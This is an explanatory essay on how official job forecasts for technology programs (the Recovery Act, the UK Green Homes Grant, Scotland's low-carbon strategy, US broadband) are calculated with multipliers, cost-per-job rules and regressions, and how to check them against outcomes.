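# How government job forecasts for technology programs have turned out, and what that means for official AI projections

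## What an official job forecast counts and how it is calculated

Governments usually announce how many jobs a new technology program will bring. They have made such forecasts for broadband networks, home insulation, chip factories, national digital strategies and, lately, artificial intelligence. The forecasts can be far off. According to the National Audit Office's *Green Homes Grant Voucher Scheme* (2021), the UK government expected in 2020 that the grant, which funded vouchers for insulation and low-carbon heating, would support up to 82,500 jobs over six months, but a year later it expected up to 5,600 over twelve months. Officials calculated the later figure from the money spent, not from a count of jobs.

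A program figure is a number of this sort, which a government or company announces in support of one program or site. A baseline forecast is a projection of the whole economy by a budget office, treasury or central bank, in which employment is one of many items. Different bodies produce the two using different methods, so a poor record for one is weak evidence by itself about the other. There are four ways to calculate a program figure, and each starts with a choice about what to count as a job.

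### What the word "jobs" covers

How a forecast counts time causes the most confusion. A job-year is one full-time job lasting one year, so a job lasting three years is three job-years. *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2009), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, uses both jobs and job-years to report a single forecast for the law, a $787 billion package of spending and tax cuts to fight the recession. It gives 3.5 million jobs as of the last quarter of 2010 and 6.8 million job-years by the end of 2012. The larger number is the sum of the average number of extra jobs in each year: 0.7 million in 2009, 3.0 million in 2010, 2.5 million in 2011 and 0.7 million in 2012. These yearly figures add up to 6.9 million because they are rounded.

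The longer a program runs, the more its total job-years exceed the number of jobs it supports at any one time. Pollin, Lala and Chakraborty (2022), in *Job Creation Estimates Through Proposed Inflation Reduction Act*, estimated that the US climate and energy law would create about 912,000 jobs a year for ten years, or 9.1 million job-years. Shortening that to "nine million jobs" overstates the number of people at work on a given day by a factor of ten.

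A similar problem arises when a forecast adds construction jobs to permanent jobs. Suppose 3,000 builders take two years to put up a factory, which then employs 300 people for twenty years. Construction and operation each provide 6,000 job-years of work. If the project were announced as "3,300 jobs", there would be no day on which all 3,300 people were employed, because the builders leave as the staff arrive.

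Job counts also differ in how they treat part-time work. Organizations that received Recovery Act money had to report full-time equivalents, meaning total hours worked divided by the hours in a full-time schedule. The usual American regional multipliers count full-time and part-time employees alike, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, an archived guide for their users. Two half-time posts therefore count as one job in Recovery Act reports but as two under the multipliers.

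A forecast can also include jobs outside the funded project. *Politicians love promising jobs. But where do the numbers come from?* (Schwab, 2020) gives the example of a city that offers tax breaks to attract a hospital. Direct jobs are those of the construction workers and hospital staff at the funded project. Indirect jobs are at suppliers, such as the firms that sell surgical equipment to the hospital. Induced jobs are in the restaurants, shops and housing trades where direct and indirect workers spend their pay.

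The multiplier is the ratio of total jobs to direct jobs. Some forecasters include induced jobs in the total and others leave them out, so readers need to check before comparing two multipliers. A program can have a high multiplier because few of its jobs are direct, even if it creates fewer jobs per dollar. Pollin and colleagues estimate that $1 million spent under the tax credit for new electric vehicles creates 1.3 direct jobs, 3.4 indirect and 3.3 induced, for a total of 8.0 and a multiplier of about 6. They estimate that the same amount spent on neighborhood transport grants creates 19.7 jobs, more than twice as many, but 11.7 of them are direct, so the multiplier is 1.7.

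Gross jobs are all the jobs connected with a program. Net jobs are what is left after subtracting deadweight and displacement. Deadweight means jobs that would have existed anyway, such as the job of a fitter whose customer would have bought the heat pump without a voucher. Displacement means jobs lost at other employers because the program drew away their workers, customers or funds. Additionality is net jobs as a share of gross jobs. Estimates of net jobs depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the program. Nobody can observe that, so two analysts can agree on every payroll record and still disagree about net jobs.

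Finally, a job "created" ought to mean a new position, while a job "saved", "retained" or (in Britain) "safeguarded" means an existing one that would otherwise have gone. In 2009 the Council of Economic Advisers set out similar definitions for recipients of Recovery Act money. A created job was a new position that the employer had filled, and a retained job was an existing one that would not have continued without the funding. To count retained jobs, employers who already had the grant had to judge what would have happened without it.

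"Supported" is the loosest of these terms. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009* (2010) that the clean-energy parts of the law had directly "saved or created" about 52,000 clean-energy jobs and "supported" another 11,000 jobs across the economy. The Council used "supported" for the jobs beyond those directly saved or created, while British officials used it for the entire Green Homes Grant forecast. In ordinary usage, a program can "support" any job whose wages it helps to pay, including one that was never in danger.

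### Spending times a multiplier

The most common method starts from an input-output table, which shows how much each industry bought from every other industry in some past year. The forecaster divides each industry's purchases by its output to find, for example, how many cents of steel, freight and accounting go into each dollar of turbines. New spending on turbines then leads to further orders, as the turbine maker buys steel, the steel mill buys ore and electricity, and so on, with each round smaller than the last.

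A simple case shows how the chain adds up. If every firm spends 40 cents of each dollar of sales on supplies from other domestic firms, then one dollar of new demand leads to total sales of

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 dollars.

With hundreds of industries, the forecaster replaces the 0.4 with a matrix *A* of purchase shares and the new demand with a list *d* of amounts by industry. Total output is then *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The forecaster multiplies each industry's extra output by its usual number of workers per dollar of output and adds up the results. To include induced jobs, the forecaster treats households as one more industry, which sells labor and buys groceries.

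This method is cheap and quick, which partly explains its popularity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), the US agency that compiles the national accounts, has run a regional version since the 1970s, called RIMS II since it was improved in the 1980s. Investors, planners and elected officials can use it to estimate a project's effect on a county or state. Pollin and colleagues used a similar model called IMPLAN, which covers 546 industries.

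The method relies on two assumptions, both of which follow from the limits of the table. The table records one year's purchases, but not how many electricians are out of work, how much factory space is empty, or what wage would persuade someone to change employers. With only that information, the model treats the supply of labor and other inputs as unlimited, so every new order adds workers as if they had been idle. The table also gives only the average mix of inputs each industry used that year. Because the model has no prices, firms in it have no reason to switch to a cheaper input when the usual one becomes scarce. The proportions therefore stay fixed, and doubling an industry's orders doubles all its inputs, including labor.

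The idle-worker assumption made sense in its original context, the economist Richard Kahn's 1931 description of an employment multiplier for government spending during a period of high unemployment. Even then, Kahn allowed for supply constraints and for the price increases that extra spending might cause, according to the literature review in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. A program may well hire people who would otherwise have no work during a slump, but in a tight labor market it hires them away from other employers, and the model still counts every hire as a gain.

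Fixed proportions cause errors that are harder to notice. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) explains that the regional model has no information on which buyers use imported goods, so it gives every buyer the market-average mix of imported and domestic products. The agency's example is a coffee roastery, which processes mostly imported beans and so may do less for other domestic industries than a fruit cannery does. A solar farm full of imported panels would be like the roastery. New industries are even harder to estimate because the table is based on past data. The current US multipliers combine national data for 2017 with regional data for 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Betony Jones, who makes job estimates for a living, told Schwab that the calculations are less precise for products such as electric-car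 batteries, where the technology is still changing and there is less data on jobs.

In *Australian National Accounts* (2019), the Australian Bureau of Statistics calls multipliers "inappropriate for economic impact analysis" and says they are likely to overstate a project's impact significantly. It ranks the lack of supply constraints as their most significant fault, followed by fixed prices and fixed ratios. It adds that induced effects assume households and governments face no budget limits, and that national multipliers don't fit small regions, which buy much of what they use from elsewhere. The Bureau recommends more complex models in which prices can change and resources can run short.

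The Australian Bureau of Statistics no longer publishes multipliers. According to its *Australian National Accounts* (2026), they last appeared with the tables for 1998–99, and the bureau dropped them from the 2001–02 issue "for several reasons". The one reason it gives is considerable debate among users over whether multipliers suited their most common use, which was to show the size of a project to support a bid for industry assistance. People sometimes say the bureau stopped because multipliers were misused, which is close to this explanation but stronger than the bureau's wording.

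The spending figure can matter as much as the multiplier, which critics of the method tend to focus on. To estimate jobs from the climate law, Pollin and colleagues first converted roughly $406 billion of public money over ten years into $984 billion of total spending. They assumed that each dollar of tax credit would draw in one private dollar, so a $7,500 credit for an electric car counts as $15,000 of spending. They call this a relatively low rate, and it may be low compared with the literature, but it still credits the program with purchases by people who would have bought the car anyway.

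Loan guarantees greatly increase the total. Two federal programs with combined appropriations of $8.6 billion could back $290 billion of lending, and the estimate counts all of that lending as new spending. These programs account for about 2.8 million of the 9.1 million job-years. Nearly a third of the total therefore depends on two assumptions: that lenders and borrowers will use all the available guarantees, and that none of their projects would go ahead without them.

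### A price per job-year

A simpler method divides the budget by a standard cost per job-year, without breaking the spending down by industry. The best-known figure comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which told US agencies in May 2009 that $92,000 of government spending creates one job-year. An agency with $11 billion to spend could therefore forecast about 120,000 job-years.

The council's economists calculated that cost per job-year from the effect of spending on the whole economy. To estimate how government purchases affect GDP, they averaged the results of the Federal Reserve's model and a leading private forecaster's. On average, a lasting rise in purchases worth 1% of GDP raises GDP by 1.05% in the first quarter and by about 1.57% after two years. They then converted output into employment using the rule of thumb that each 1% increase in GDP adds about one million jobs. Employment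 rises by less than output because some of the extra output comes from longer hours and higher productivity. Half of the jobs arrive in the same quarter as the extra output, a third in the next, and a sixth in the one after that. The economists calculated that $100 billion of spending would produce 1,085,355 job-years, at $92,136 each. Their estimates were $145,351 per job-year for tax cuts and $116,603 for aid to state governments.

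The council expected readers to notice that most workers earned much less than $92,000. The figure is higher because part of the money goes to profits, rents and benefits, and part pays people who already have jobs to work more hours. As a check, the council noted that GDP per worker was about $105,000.

The estimate depends most on the multiplier of 1.57. The council took it from simulations in which the Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady, because rates were already near zero and would probably stay there. Normally the central bank raises rates when the government spends more, and private spending falls in response. The council classed 64% of the job-years as direct and indirect and 36% as induced. If higher interest rates eliminated the induced job-years, the same arithmetic would give a cost of about $144,000 per job-year. The $92,000 rule was calculated for 2009, so a government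 that used it in a boom would be assuming recession conditions.

The council called the rule "somewhat crude" because it ignores differences in wages and costs between projects and between regions. The economists derived the rule from their national estimate so that agency figures would agree with the national total. That agreement is therefore not evidence that either is correct. *Estimating Job Creation by State* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2009) also used the national estimate, dividing it among the states because detailed spending plans for each state did not yet exist, and warned that the results were "inherently more speculative".

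People outside government calculated the cost per job themselves and got different results. ABC News' *$160,000 Per Stimulus Job?* (2009) divides $160 billion by one million jobs. Jared Bernstein, the vice president's chief economist, called this "calculator abuse" and gave a figure of $92,000 instead, while acknowledging that it was for the whole package as of the end of 2010. The two figures differ because the first compares money spent so far with jobs at one moment, while the second comes from a simulation of job-years over four years.

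### A statistical link

For a technology that spreads across the whole economy, the money spent on building it may matter less to a forecaster than whether places with more of the technology gain more jobs. The forecaster compares many regions or countries, estimates how much faster employment grew where the technology spread further, and applies that relationship to the spread expected from a new program.

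In a hypothetical example, past data show that employment is 1% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of households with a connection. If a program is expected to raise coverage by 20 points in a region with two million jobs, the forecast is 2% of two million, or 40,000 jobs, and the calculation does not use the program's budget.

Some forecasts use job growth in places that already have a technology to predict growth in the places that will get it next. The classic examples are studies of broadband penetration and employment. The forecaster has to assume that the technology caused the earlier growth, but network companies like to build where incomes and populations are already growing, so employment and connections would rise together even if connections had no effect. The forecaster also has to assume that the next places will respond as the earlier ones did. Late adopters are often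 poorer or more remote, which may be why they are late, and they may respond differently.

### Adding up promises

In the last method, officials add up the jobs that companies or local authorities say they will create when they apply for money, without any economic analysis. A single large promise can also become an official number, as when Wisconsin agreed to provide billions of dollars for a display factory where the electronics maker Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs. In a variant, a promoter takes the number of staff at one existing site, such as a data center, and scales it up to estimate jobs at sites that nobody has built.

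This method assumes that applicants will do what they say and that their plans don't conflict. The first assumption is doubtful because forecasting more jobs makes an application stronger. The second fails when firms compete. If ten firms each plan to win the same customers or hire the same few hundred specialists, their forecasts can't all come true, even if every firm is honest. The total also doesn't show how many of the jobs would have been created without the grant, known as deadweight, unless the form asks what the applicant would do without it and somebody checks the answer.

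Under the Recovery Act, jobs were hard to add up even after the money had gone out. Recipients reported 640,000 jobs for the third quarter of 2009. The Council of Economic Advisers judged this broadly consistent with its own, larger estimates after allowing for the limited scope of the reports, which covered about a third of the act's money and left out suppliers and induced jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that recipients had used inconsistent methods and that some had claimed job numbers that were implausible for the size of their grants. Job promises on application forms are weaker evidence than these reports, which described work already under way.

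### One program, 10,000 jobs or 1,500

A hypothetical program shows how these choices change the number of jobs attributed to the same budget. A government spends $1 billion over three years on a new technology. Each $1 million pays for 5 direct job-years, and the multiplier is 2. An evaluator estimates that 40% of the jobs would have existed anyway and that 25% of the rest come at the expense of other employers.

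| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct job-years | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 |
| Total gross job-years | 5,000 × 2 | 10,000 |
| After 40% deadweight | 10,000 × 0.60 | 6,000 |
| After 25% displacement | 6,000 × 0.75 | 4,500 |
| Net jobs at any one time, over three years | 4,500 ÷ 3 | 1,500 |

A minister can say that the program supports 10,000 jobs while a critic, using the same facts, says that it adds 1,500. The minister's figure is almost seven times the critic's. Counting job-years instead of people at work at one time accounts for a factor of three, and counting gross instead of net jobs accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2.

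Some rows of the table are more reliable than others. Anyone with access to the payrolls can check the 5 direct job-years per $1 million. The multiplier comes from a published table and has the faults that the Australian statisticians list. The 40% and the 25% are judgments about what would have happened without the program, and they affect the result a lot. At 70% deadweight, which is plausible for a subsidy on something people were already buying, the net figure falls from 4,500 job-years to 2,250. The result also depends on how the percentages are applied. An evaluator who subtracts both from the original 10,000 gets 3,500 instead of 4,500.

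The American rule of $92,000 per job-year implies about 10,850 job-years for the same billion dollars. That is close to the gross figure in the table, but the council meant it as a net figure, because its model compared employment with a baseline without stimulus.

### What appraisal guidance requires

The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026) is the current guidance that departments must use when they develop proposals for significant public spending. Its starting point on employment is "full displacement of jobs". Officials should generally assume that workers leaving other jobs in the country will fill all the new posts, and that the program will take nobody out of unemployment. Under that assumption, the invented program's 4,500 net job-years become zero for national employment.

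Officials can argue for more, but the guidance requires exceptional circumstances in a local economy, transparent reasoning, compelling evidence and approval from their organization's chief economist. The UK government also bars them from counting the multiplier effects of household spending as a benefit when they compare options. Almost any public spending has such effects, so they don't help officials choose between projects.

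Additionality matters again when officials assess a particular place. A town can gain jobs even if the country doesn't, and the Green Book calls for credible, objective evidence of how much of the local gain is additional. Besides deadweight and displacement, it tells officials to look for leakage, where effects fall outside the target area, and substitution, where a firm replaces one kind of worker with another to qualify for help without employing more people. Officials must show local results next to the figure for the whole country, so that a factory moving from one town to another isn't mistaken for national growth.

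Assuming zero net jobs is a crude default that suits normal times better than a deep recession. In 2009, American economists had good reason to think that millions of workers were idle and that interest rates would not change, so full displacement would have been a poor assumption. The two governments disagree less about economics than it seems, since each adopted a rule of thumb about spare capacity. A forecaster who uses either rule should be able to say whether there are idle workers with the right skills in the right place. For specialized technical work, there may be none even when general unemployment is high.

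Officials appraise a program before it is approved, but the press release is a separate document, so a program appraised as adding no jobs nationally can still be announced as creating 10,000. As a further safeguard, the Green Book requires officials to cut their initial estimates of benefits because forecasters tend to be too optimistic. The cut should preferably be a percentage based on how far their own department's past forecasts missed, which requires a record of how those forecasts turned out. Sara Hinkley, a labor economist at Berkeley, told Schwab that people seldom go back to check how accurate the models were.

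## How to check a forecast against what happened

Checking a job forecast takes four steps: finding the document that first gave the number, writing down exactly what the number covers, choosing an outcome measure that covers the same thing, and dividing the outcome by the forecast. Most mistakes happen in the first three steps, and they can make a government look better or worse than it deserves.

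### From the original document to a ratio

The original document matters because forecasts change as people repeat them. In January 2010 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the Recovery Act's clean-energy investments would create more than 700,000 job-years by the end of 2012. Heather Zichal wrote in a White House blog post, *Progress on Green Jobs from the Recovery Act*, that the investments would create "more than 700,000" jobs by 2012, which changed the unit from job-years to jobs. Over four years, 700,000 job-years is about 175,000 people at work at a time, so anyone who checked the blog's version would look for four times as many workers as the council had forecast.

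The second step is to write down the forecast's unit, definition, place and date. Definitions cause the most trouble with new technologies, because no standard industry code matches them. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates that the country's "low carbon and renewable energy economy" employed the equivalent of 304,000 full-time workers in 2024. Using a broader definition of "green jobs", it provisionally counts 652,100 for the same year. A forecast of 600,000 green jobs could therefore look roughly right or about double the actual figure, depending on the definition. It also helps to copy the forecast's exact wording, because an outcome of 3,000 contradicts a forecast of "5,000 jobs" but not one of "up to 5,000 jobs".

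The next step is to find an outcome measure that matches the forecast on all four points. The notes should also record the measure's publication date, because statisticians revise their estimates. The first official estimate of Scotland's low-carbon jobs for 2014 was 21,500, and a later release raised it to 23,200.

The last step is the realization ratio:

realization ratio = measured outcome ÷ forecast

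If a government forecast 2,000 direct job-years and payrolls show 1,200, the ratio of actual to forecast is 0.6. When a forecast includes existing jobs, comparing totals can hide a shortfall in growth. Suppose officials expect an industry to grow from 10,000 jobs to 20,000, and it reaches 12,000. The ratio of totals is 0.6, but the industry added only 2,000 of the 10,000 new jobs forecast, so the ratio for growth is 0.2. If the industry had added no jobs, the ratio of totals would still be 0.5.

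### Three kinds of outcome evidence

An employer with a grant can count the workers it pays from that grant, so recipients' own reports are a reasonable check on a forecast of direct, gross jobs. They aren't useful for checking much else. The Recovery Act reports, for instance, left out suppliers, induced jobs and most of the act's money, so nobody could confirm a national total from them alone.

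Official industry statistics come from surveys and payroll records that statisticians collect whether or not a program exists. Firms don't supply this data to justify a grant, and the data also cover firms that never received one. The statistics can show whether an industry grew as forecast, but not why. Grant Allan's *Measuring the economic successes of low carbon and renewable policies in Scotland* describes the official low-carbon figures as "silent on the drivers of this employment". A new job at a wind farm may replace one at a coal plant, and the low-carbon survey would record only the wind farm job. Estimates for small industries also have large sampling errors, so a rise or fall from one year to the next may not be real.

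Only a counterfactual estimate can measure net jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers made such estimates for the whole Recovery Act in two ways. One used an economic model to calculate the effect of the spending and tax cuts. The other projected employment statistically from its earlier path and attributed the difference between the projection and actual employment to the act. The two methods produced estimates of between 2.5 and 3.6 million additional jobs by the second quarter of 2010. An obvious weakness of the statistical method is that the difference also includes the effects of the government's rescue of the financial system, which was happening at the same time.

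A better approach, where the data allow it, is to compare places. Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that a program reached with the change in similar places that it did not reach. Here is an invented example:

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the program | 50,000 | 53,000 | +6% |
| Similar towns without it | 40,000 | 41,600 | +4% |

Employment in the program towns rose from 50,000 to 53,000, while employment in the other towns grew by 4% without any program. If the program towns would also have grown by 4% without it, they would have reached 52,000 jobs, so the program's estimated effect is 1,000 jobs. The forecast was 4,000 net jobs, so the realization ratio is 0.25. A minister who credited the program with all 3,000 new jobs would get 0.75.

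The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the program. Economists check this assumption against growth in earlier years. If the program towns were already growing two points faster before the money arrived, the estimated effect disappears. The estimate also depends on comparing percentages rather than raw numbers, since subtracting 1,600 jobs from 3,000 would have given an effect of 1,400.

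The comparison can also overstate the gain if the program displaces jobs from the comparison towns. Suppose those towns lost 400 jobs to the program and would otherwise have grown by 5%, to 42,000 jobs. At that rate, the program towns would have reached 52,500 without the program, so their true gain is 500 jobs, compared with 1,000 in the simple calculation. Subtracting the 400 displaced jobs leaves a net gain of 100 across the two groups. The comparison also leaves out effects that reach every town equally, such as higher national interest rates.

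### Running the model twice

Christina Romer, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, forecast about 720,000 clean-energy job-years through 2012 in *Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (April 2010). The council's economists had used their model of the whole economy to convert spending into jobs. The White House's *The Recovery Act Made The Largest Single Investment In Clean Energy* (2016) gives a new estimate by the council, that the clean-energy programs supported roughly 900,000 job-years from 2009 to 2015. Dividing this estimate by the 2010 forecast gives a realization ratio of 1.25, which makes the forecast look too cautious.

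That ratio is invalid because the two periods differ. The forecast covers 2009 to 2012 and averages 180,000 jobs a year, while the later estimate covers three more years and averages about 129,000. The definitions may differ as well. Romer separated the 80,000 clean-energy jobs that existed by early 2010 from another 20,000 that the spending supported elsewhere. But in 2016, the White House placed all 900,000 job-years in "innovative clean energy fields".

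The more serious problem is that the 900,000 is itself an estimate. The White House cites no count of workers and no comparison with places that received less money. Its fact sheet doesn't describe the council's method, but the number is close to what the council's 2009 rule of thumb would produce. The act devoted about $90 billion to clean energy, which at $92,000 per job-year gives roughly 978,000 job-years. That is within 10% of the 2016 figure, and anyone could have calculated it from the budget and the rule before the government spent any of the money.

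If the council again used a model to turn spending into jobs, as it had in 2010, the only new information in the 2016 figure is how much money was spent and when. This is useful because programs often spend late or not at all. But comparing the figure with the forecast tests only the spending schedule, not the number of jobs per dollar. If each job-year really cost twice as much as the model assumed, the forecast and the later estimate would both be twice as high as they should be, and the ratio between them would be the same.

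The council's second number is therefore no evidence that the first was right, although the 720,000 may still be correct. Better evidence has to come from employment data. Outside economists have since used such data to compare areas that received more of the green funding with areas that received less, and others have made similar comparisons of counties under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidizes semiconductor factories.

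### Scotland's 130,000 low-carbon jobs

Comparing a forecast with an outcome that measures something different can also make the forecast look worse than it was. The Scottish Government's *A Low Carbon Economic Strategy for Scotland* (2010) forecast that jobs in the low-carbon sector could rise from 70,000 to 130,000 by 2020. Of the 60,000 new jobs, 26,000 would be in renewable energy, 26,000 in low-carbon technologies such as building technology and alternative fuels, and 8,000 in environmental management. Officials wrote "could", but they also listed the 60,000 jobs among the government's aims.

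Critics later compared the forecast of 130,000 jobs with official statistics. *Broken Promises and Offshored Jobs*, by the Scottish Trades Union Congress, cited 21,400 direct jobs in 2017. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, called the 130,000 a pledge and reported an official figure of 20,500 for 2020. Either figure gives a realization ratio of 0.16.

But the two counts cover different things. Allan, McGregor and Swales (2014), in *Scotland's green jobs conundrum*, traced the 70,000 to a study by the consultancy Innovas, which found 73,960 jobs in 2008–09. Innovas included 6,200 jobs in water and waste water, 5,810 in recovery and recycling and 3,650 in waste management. Its largest category, alternative fuels, had 17,780 jobs. The official survey's category of the same name had 400 direct jobs in Scotland in 2017, so the two categories can hardly cover the same activities.

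Firms that do several kinds of work are also hard to classify. In 2004 Jim Wallace, then Scotland's enterprise minister, told parliament about a worker whose company makes widgets for a wind-turbine factory and for other customers. He was not sure how anyone could define that job as green. Innovas put such a company in the low-carbon supply chain if low-carbon components made up at least 20% of its sales. The Office for National Statistics asks businesses to place themselves in 17 low-carbon sectors and counts only the part of their activity that is directly low-carbon.

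The official survey first covered 2014, so nobody knows what it would have shown in 2010. If it had shown about 20,000 jobs, most of the gap between the forecast of 130,000 and the official count of 20,500 would already have existed when the government published the strategy. Adding suppliers brings the official count closer to the Innovas definition, although it still leaves out waste and water jobs. With suppliers included, Scotland had 46,400 jobs in 2017, according to the STUC, which raises the ratio of counted jobs to forecast jobs to 0.36.

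Comparing growth avoids much of this problem, because each count is then measured against its own starting point. First, though, the forecast needs a check of its own, since its growth rate doesn't produce its total. Growing by 4% a year for ten years, 70,000 jobs become

70,000 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 103,600.

Growing from 70,000 to 130,000 jobs in ten years takes 6.4% a year. Even counting twelve years of growth from 2008, when the Innovas data begin, 4% a year gives only about 112,000 jobs. The strategy also cites a growth rate of 5.3% a year for the world market in low-carbon goods, and at that rate 70,000 jobs would become 130,000 in twelve years. The total may have come from that calculation, or the match may be a coincidence. The STUC repeated the 4% and the 130,000 together in its criticism, apparently without noticing that they are inconsistent.

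By the official measure, jobs fell from 23,200 in 2014 to 20,500 in 2020. The table shows how many jobs there would have been at each of the two growth rates the strategy implied.

| Path from 23,200 jobs in 2014 | Jobs in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 6.4% a year, enough to reach the strategy's total | 33,600 |
| 4% a year, the strategy's stated rate | 29,400 |
| Official estimate | 20,500 |

The Office for National Statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of 16,800 to 24,100 for the 2020 figure. The fall since 2014 could therefore be sampling error, so it doesn't show that Scotland lost low-carbon jobs. The missing growth is harder to explain by sampling error, because even the slower path ends well above the interval. The pandemic isn't a good explanation either, because the 2020 count includes workers on furlough and the 2019 figure was already down to 21,700. Fewer firms than usual answered the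 survey for those two years, but the office found no sign that this biased its main estimates.

The narrower definition does not explain the shortfall either. Under the strategy, 52,000 of the 60,000 new jobs were to be in renewable energy and low-carbon technologies, which the official survey was designed to measure. If the forecast had been right, the narrower count should have grown faster than the broad one.

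The remaining gap in the evidence is 2010 to 2014, when the official series would not show rapid growth. The industry association Scottish Renewables surveyed its own sector, and Allan and colleagues report that its count rose only from 11,136 jobs to 11,695 between the surveys for 2011 and 2013. The strategy had expected renewable energy jobs to more than double in a decade.

Growth did come later. The Office for National Statistics estimated 28,300 Scottish jobs for 2021, and STUC (2026) reports official figures of 36,300 for 2023 and 35,200 for 2024. Jobs grew by an average of a little over 4% a year from 2014 to 2024, almost exactly the rate in the strategy. But the forecast was for 2020, when there was no measurable growth. A critic can fairly say that the expected boom had not arrived by then, but not that only 16% of the jobs appeared, because no one has counted the 2020 workforce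 using the definition behind the 130,000.

### Offshore wind, a closer match

Scotland's offshore-wind forecasts are easier to check. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Holyrood pitches renewables target even higher* (2010) quotes a September 2010 statement that cited work by Scottish Enterprise, the public development agency, which had found potential for up to 28,000 direct jobs serving the Scottish, UK and world markets for offshore turbines. Two months later, the low-carbon strategy gave "up to 20,000 jobs" for offshore wind, without specifying whether they were direct. Someone checking the strategy's forecast would therefore use a figure almost 30% lower than someone checking the one in the September statement.

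The official survey's offshore wind category covers generating the electricity; designing, making and installing the equipment; and maintaining it afterwards. This is close to what "direct jobs" should mean here. Scottish Renewables counted only 943 offshore-wind jobs in 2011, so the total is nearly the same as the growth since 2010, and using either gives almost the same ratio.

According to the STUC's figures, Scotland had 1,100 direct offshore-wind jobs in 2016 and 1,900 in 2017. The average is 1,500, or about 5% of the 28,000 forecast. These figures are rough. The 2017 estimate has a standard error of about 35% of its value, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 600 to 3,200, the top of which is still only 11% of the forecast.

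Those counts are from three or four years before 2020, and the industry may have grown in between. Scottish Renewables' *More than 27,000 jobs supported by Scotland's renewable energy sector* (2022) reports an estimate by the Fraser of Allander Institute, an economics institute at the University of Strathclyde, that offshore wind supported 6,735 full-time equivalent jobs across the Scottish economy in 2020. That total includes suppliers and wider spending effects, so direct jobs in 2020 must have been fewer. It is 24% of the September figure of 28,000 and 34% of the strategy's 20,000. By 2024 direct jobs had reached 5,600, a fifth of the September figure.

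The forecasters wrote "up to", so a lower outcome does not prove the forecast wrong. The September statement also gave no year for the 28,000 figure, though it referred to investment planned over the next decade. But less than a quarter of the direct jobs existed at the end of that decade, and probably closer to a tenth, so the figure was a poor guide for anyone who used it to plan a port or a training college.

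## Broadband programs

A broadband program can add jobs in two ways. Crews lay cable and install equipment until the network is complete, and businesses that use the faster connections may later grow and hire. The number of construction jobs depends mostly on how much is spent on building the network, and the number of later jobs on how many people gain a connection and what they do with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Broadband Infrastructure Programs in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* gives both kinds of jobs as reasons for the US broadband stimulus of 2009. The best-known estimate of the later jobs had been published two years before the stimulus.

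### 300,000 jobs per percentage point

Crandall, Lehr and Litan (2007), in *The Effects of Broadband Deployment on Output and Employment*, estimated that each percentage point of broadband penetration goes with almost 300,000 more US jobs. They compared the 48 contiguous states, using a regression to relate each state's growth in private nonfarm employment from 2003 to 2005 to the number of broadband lines per person it had in 2003. The regression also allowed for temperature, business taxes, union membership, education, wages and region. In simplified form, the result was

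employment in 2005 ÷ employment in 2003 = constant + 0.593 × lines per person + other factors.

One more broadband line per hundred people was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more job growth over two years. A second regression, for 2004 to 2005, gave 0.2 points. The economists summarized these results as 0.2% to 0.3% more jobs a year and applied that to the 114 million private nonfarm jobs of 2006, which gave 293,200 jobs.

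The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 48 data points. Even if the model is right, the standard error of the two-year result implies a 95% range of roughly 110,000 to 480,000 jobs. The link between broadband and employment also loses statistical significance when the regression leaves out the regional variables, and the link with economic output was never significant. The economists also said the jobs could appear only if the economy had idle workers.

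"Penetration" here means lines per person, not the share of households connected. One point is about 3 million lines, so the estimate amounts to one job for every ten lines. Wallsten (2009), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of the Broadband Stimulus Plan*, calculated that connecting every area without broadband would raise the share of households subscribing by only 3 to 4 points. With about 115 million households, that is 3.5 to 4.6 million lines, or 340,000 to 450,000 jobs at the 2007 rate. Mistaking household points for points of lines per person would give 900,000 to 1.2 million jobs. The share of households subscribing was already growing by 3 to 5 points a year without any stimulus.

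Advocates soon dropped the condition about idle workers. The campaign site Speed Matters said that employment "expands by nearly 300,000 jobs" with every percentage point. At the end of January 2009, as Congress debated the stimulus, Crandall called this and similar estimates "a gross overestimate", according to Internet News' *Experts Question Broadband Spending, Jobs* (2009). The White House based its long-term forecast on a different study. But the contractor that later evaluated the program for the government listed the 2007 result among the findings it might use, and misdescribed it as the effect of broadband *availability*. The original regression used lines in use, which exclude households that could subscribe but don't.

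A correlation across states might not apply to subsidized lines. Crandall (2008) warned in a set of slides that the correlation did not prove broadband promotes job growth. Companies tend to build where the economy is already growing, while subsidies go to places where companies saw too little profit to build. A comparison of states also can't distinguish new jobs from jobs that moved from another state, so multiplying the difference between states by the national workforce counts jobs that moved as new ones.

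Ford (2018) tested the 2007 result in *Is Faster Better*. He rebuilt the data and got nearly the same coefficient, 0.571. He then kept the broadband figures for 2003 and 2004 but replaced the employment figures with those for the mid-1990s, when broadband had barely begun. Lines in 2003 can't have caused hiring in 1996, so a sound model should have shown no effect. Instead, the two-year coefficients ranged from 0.42 to 0.61, and all were statistically significant. States that would later have many broadband lines were already adding jobs faster, for reasons the regression did not account for.

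Ford concluded that the 2007 correlation was probably spurious, but he did not rule out an economic benefit from broadband. His test shows that the regression could have produced a figure near 300,000 even if the true effect were zero. He found the same problem when he studied faster connections. Between 2013 and 2015, jobs grew 1.8 percentage points more in counties where most service ran at 25 megabits per second (Mbps) than in counties where most ran at 10 Mbps. When he compared only counties with similar characteristics, such as population and education, the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 0.25 points.

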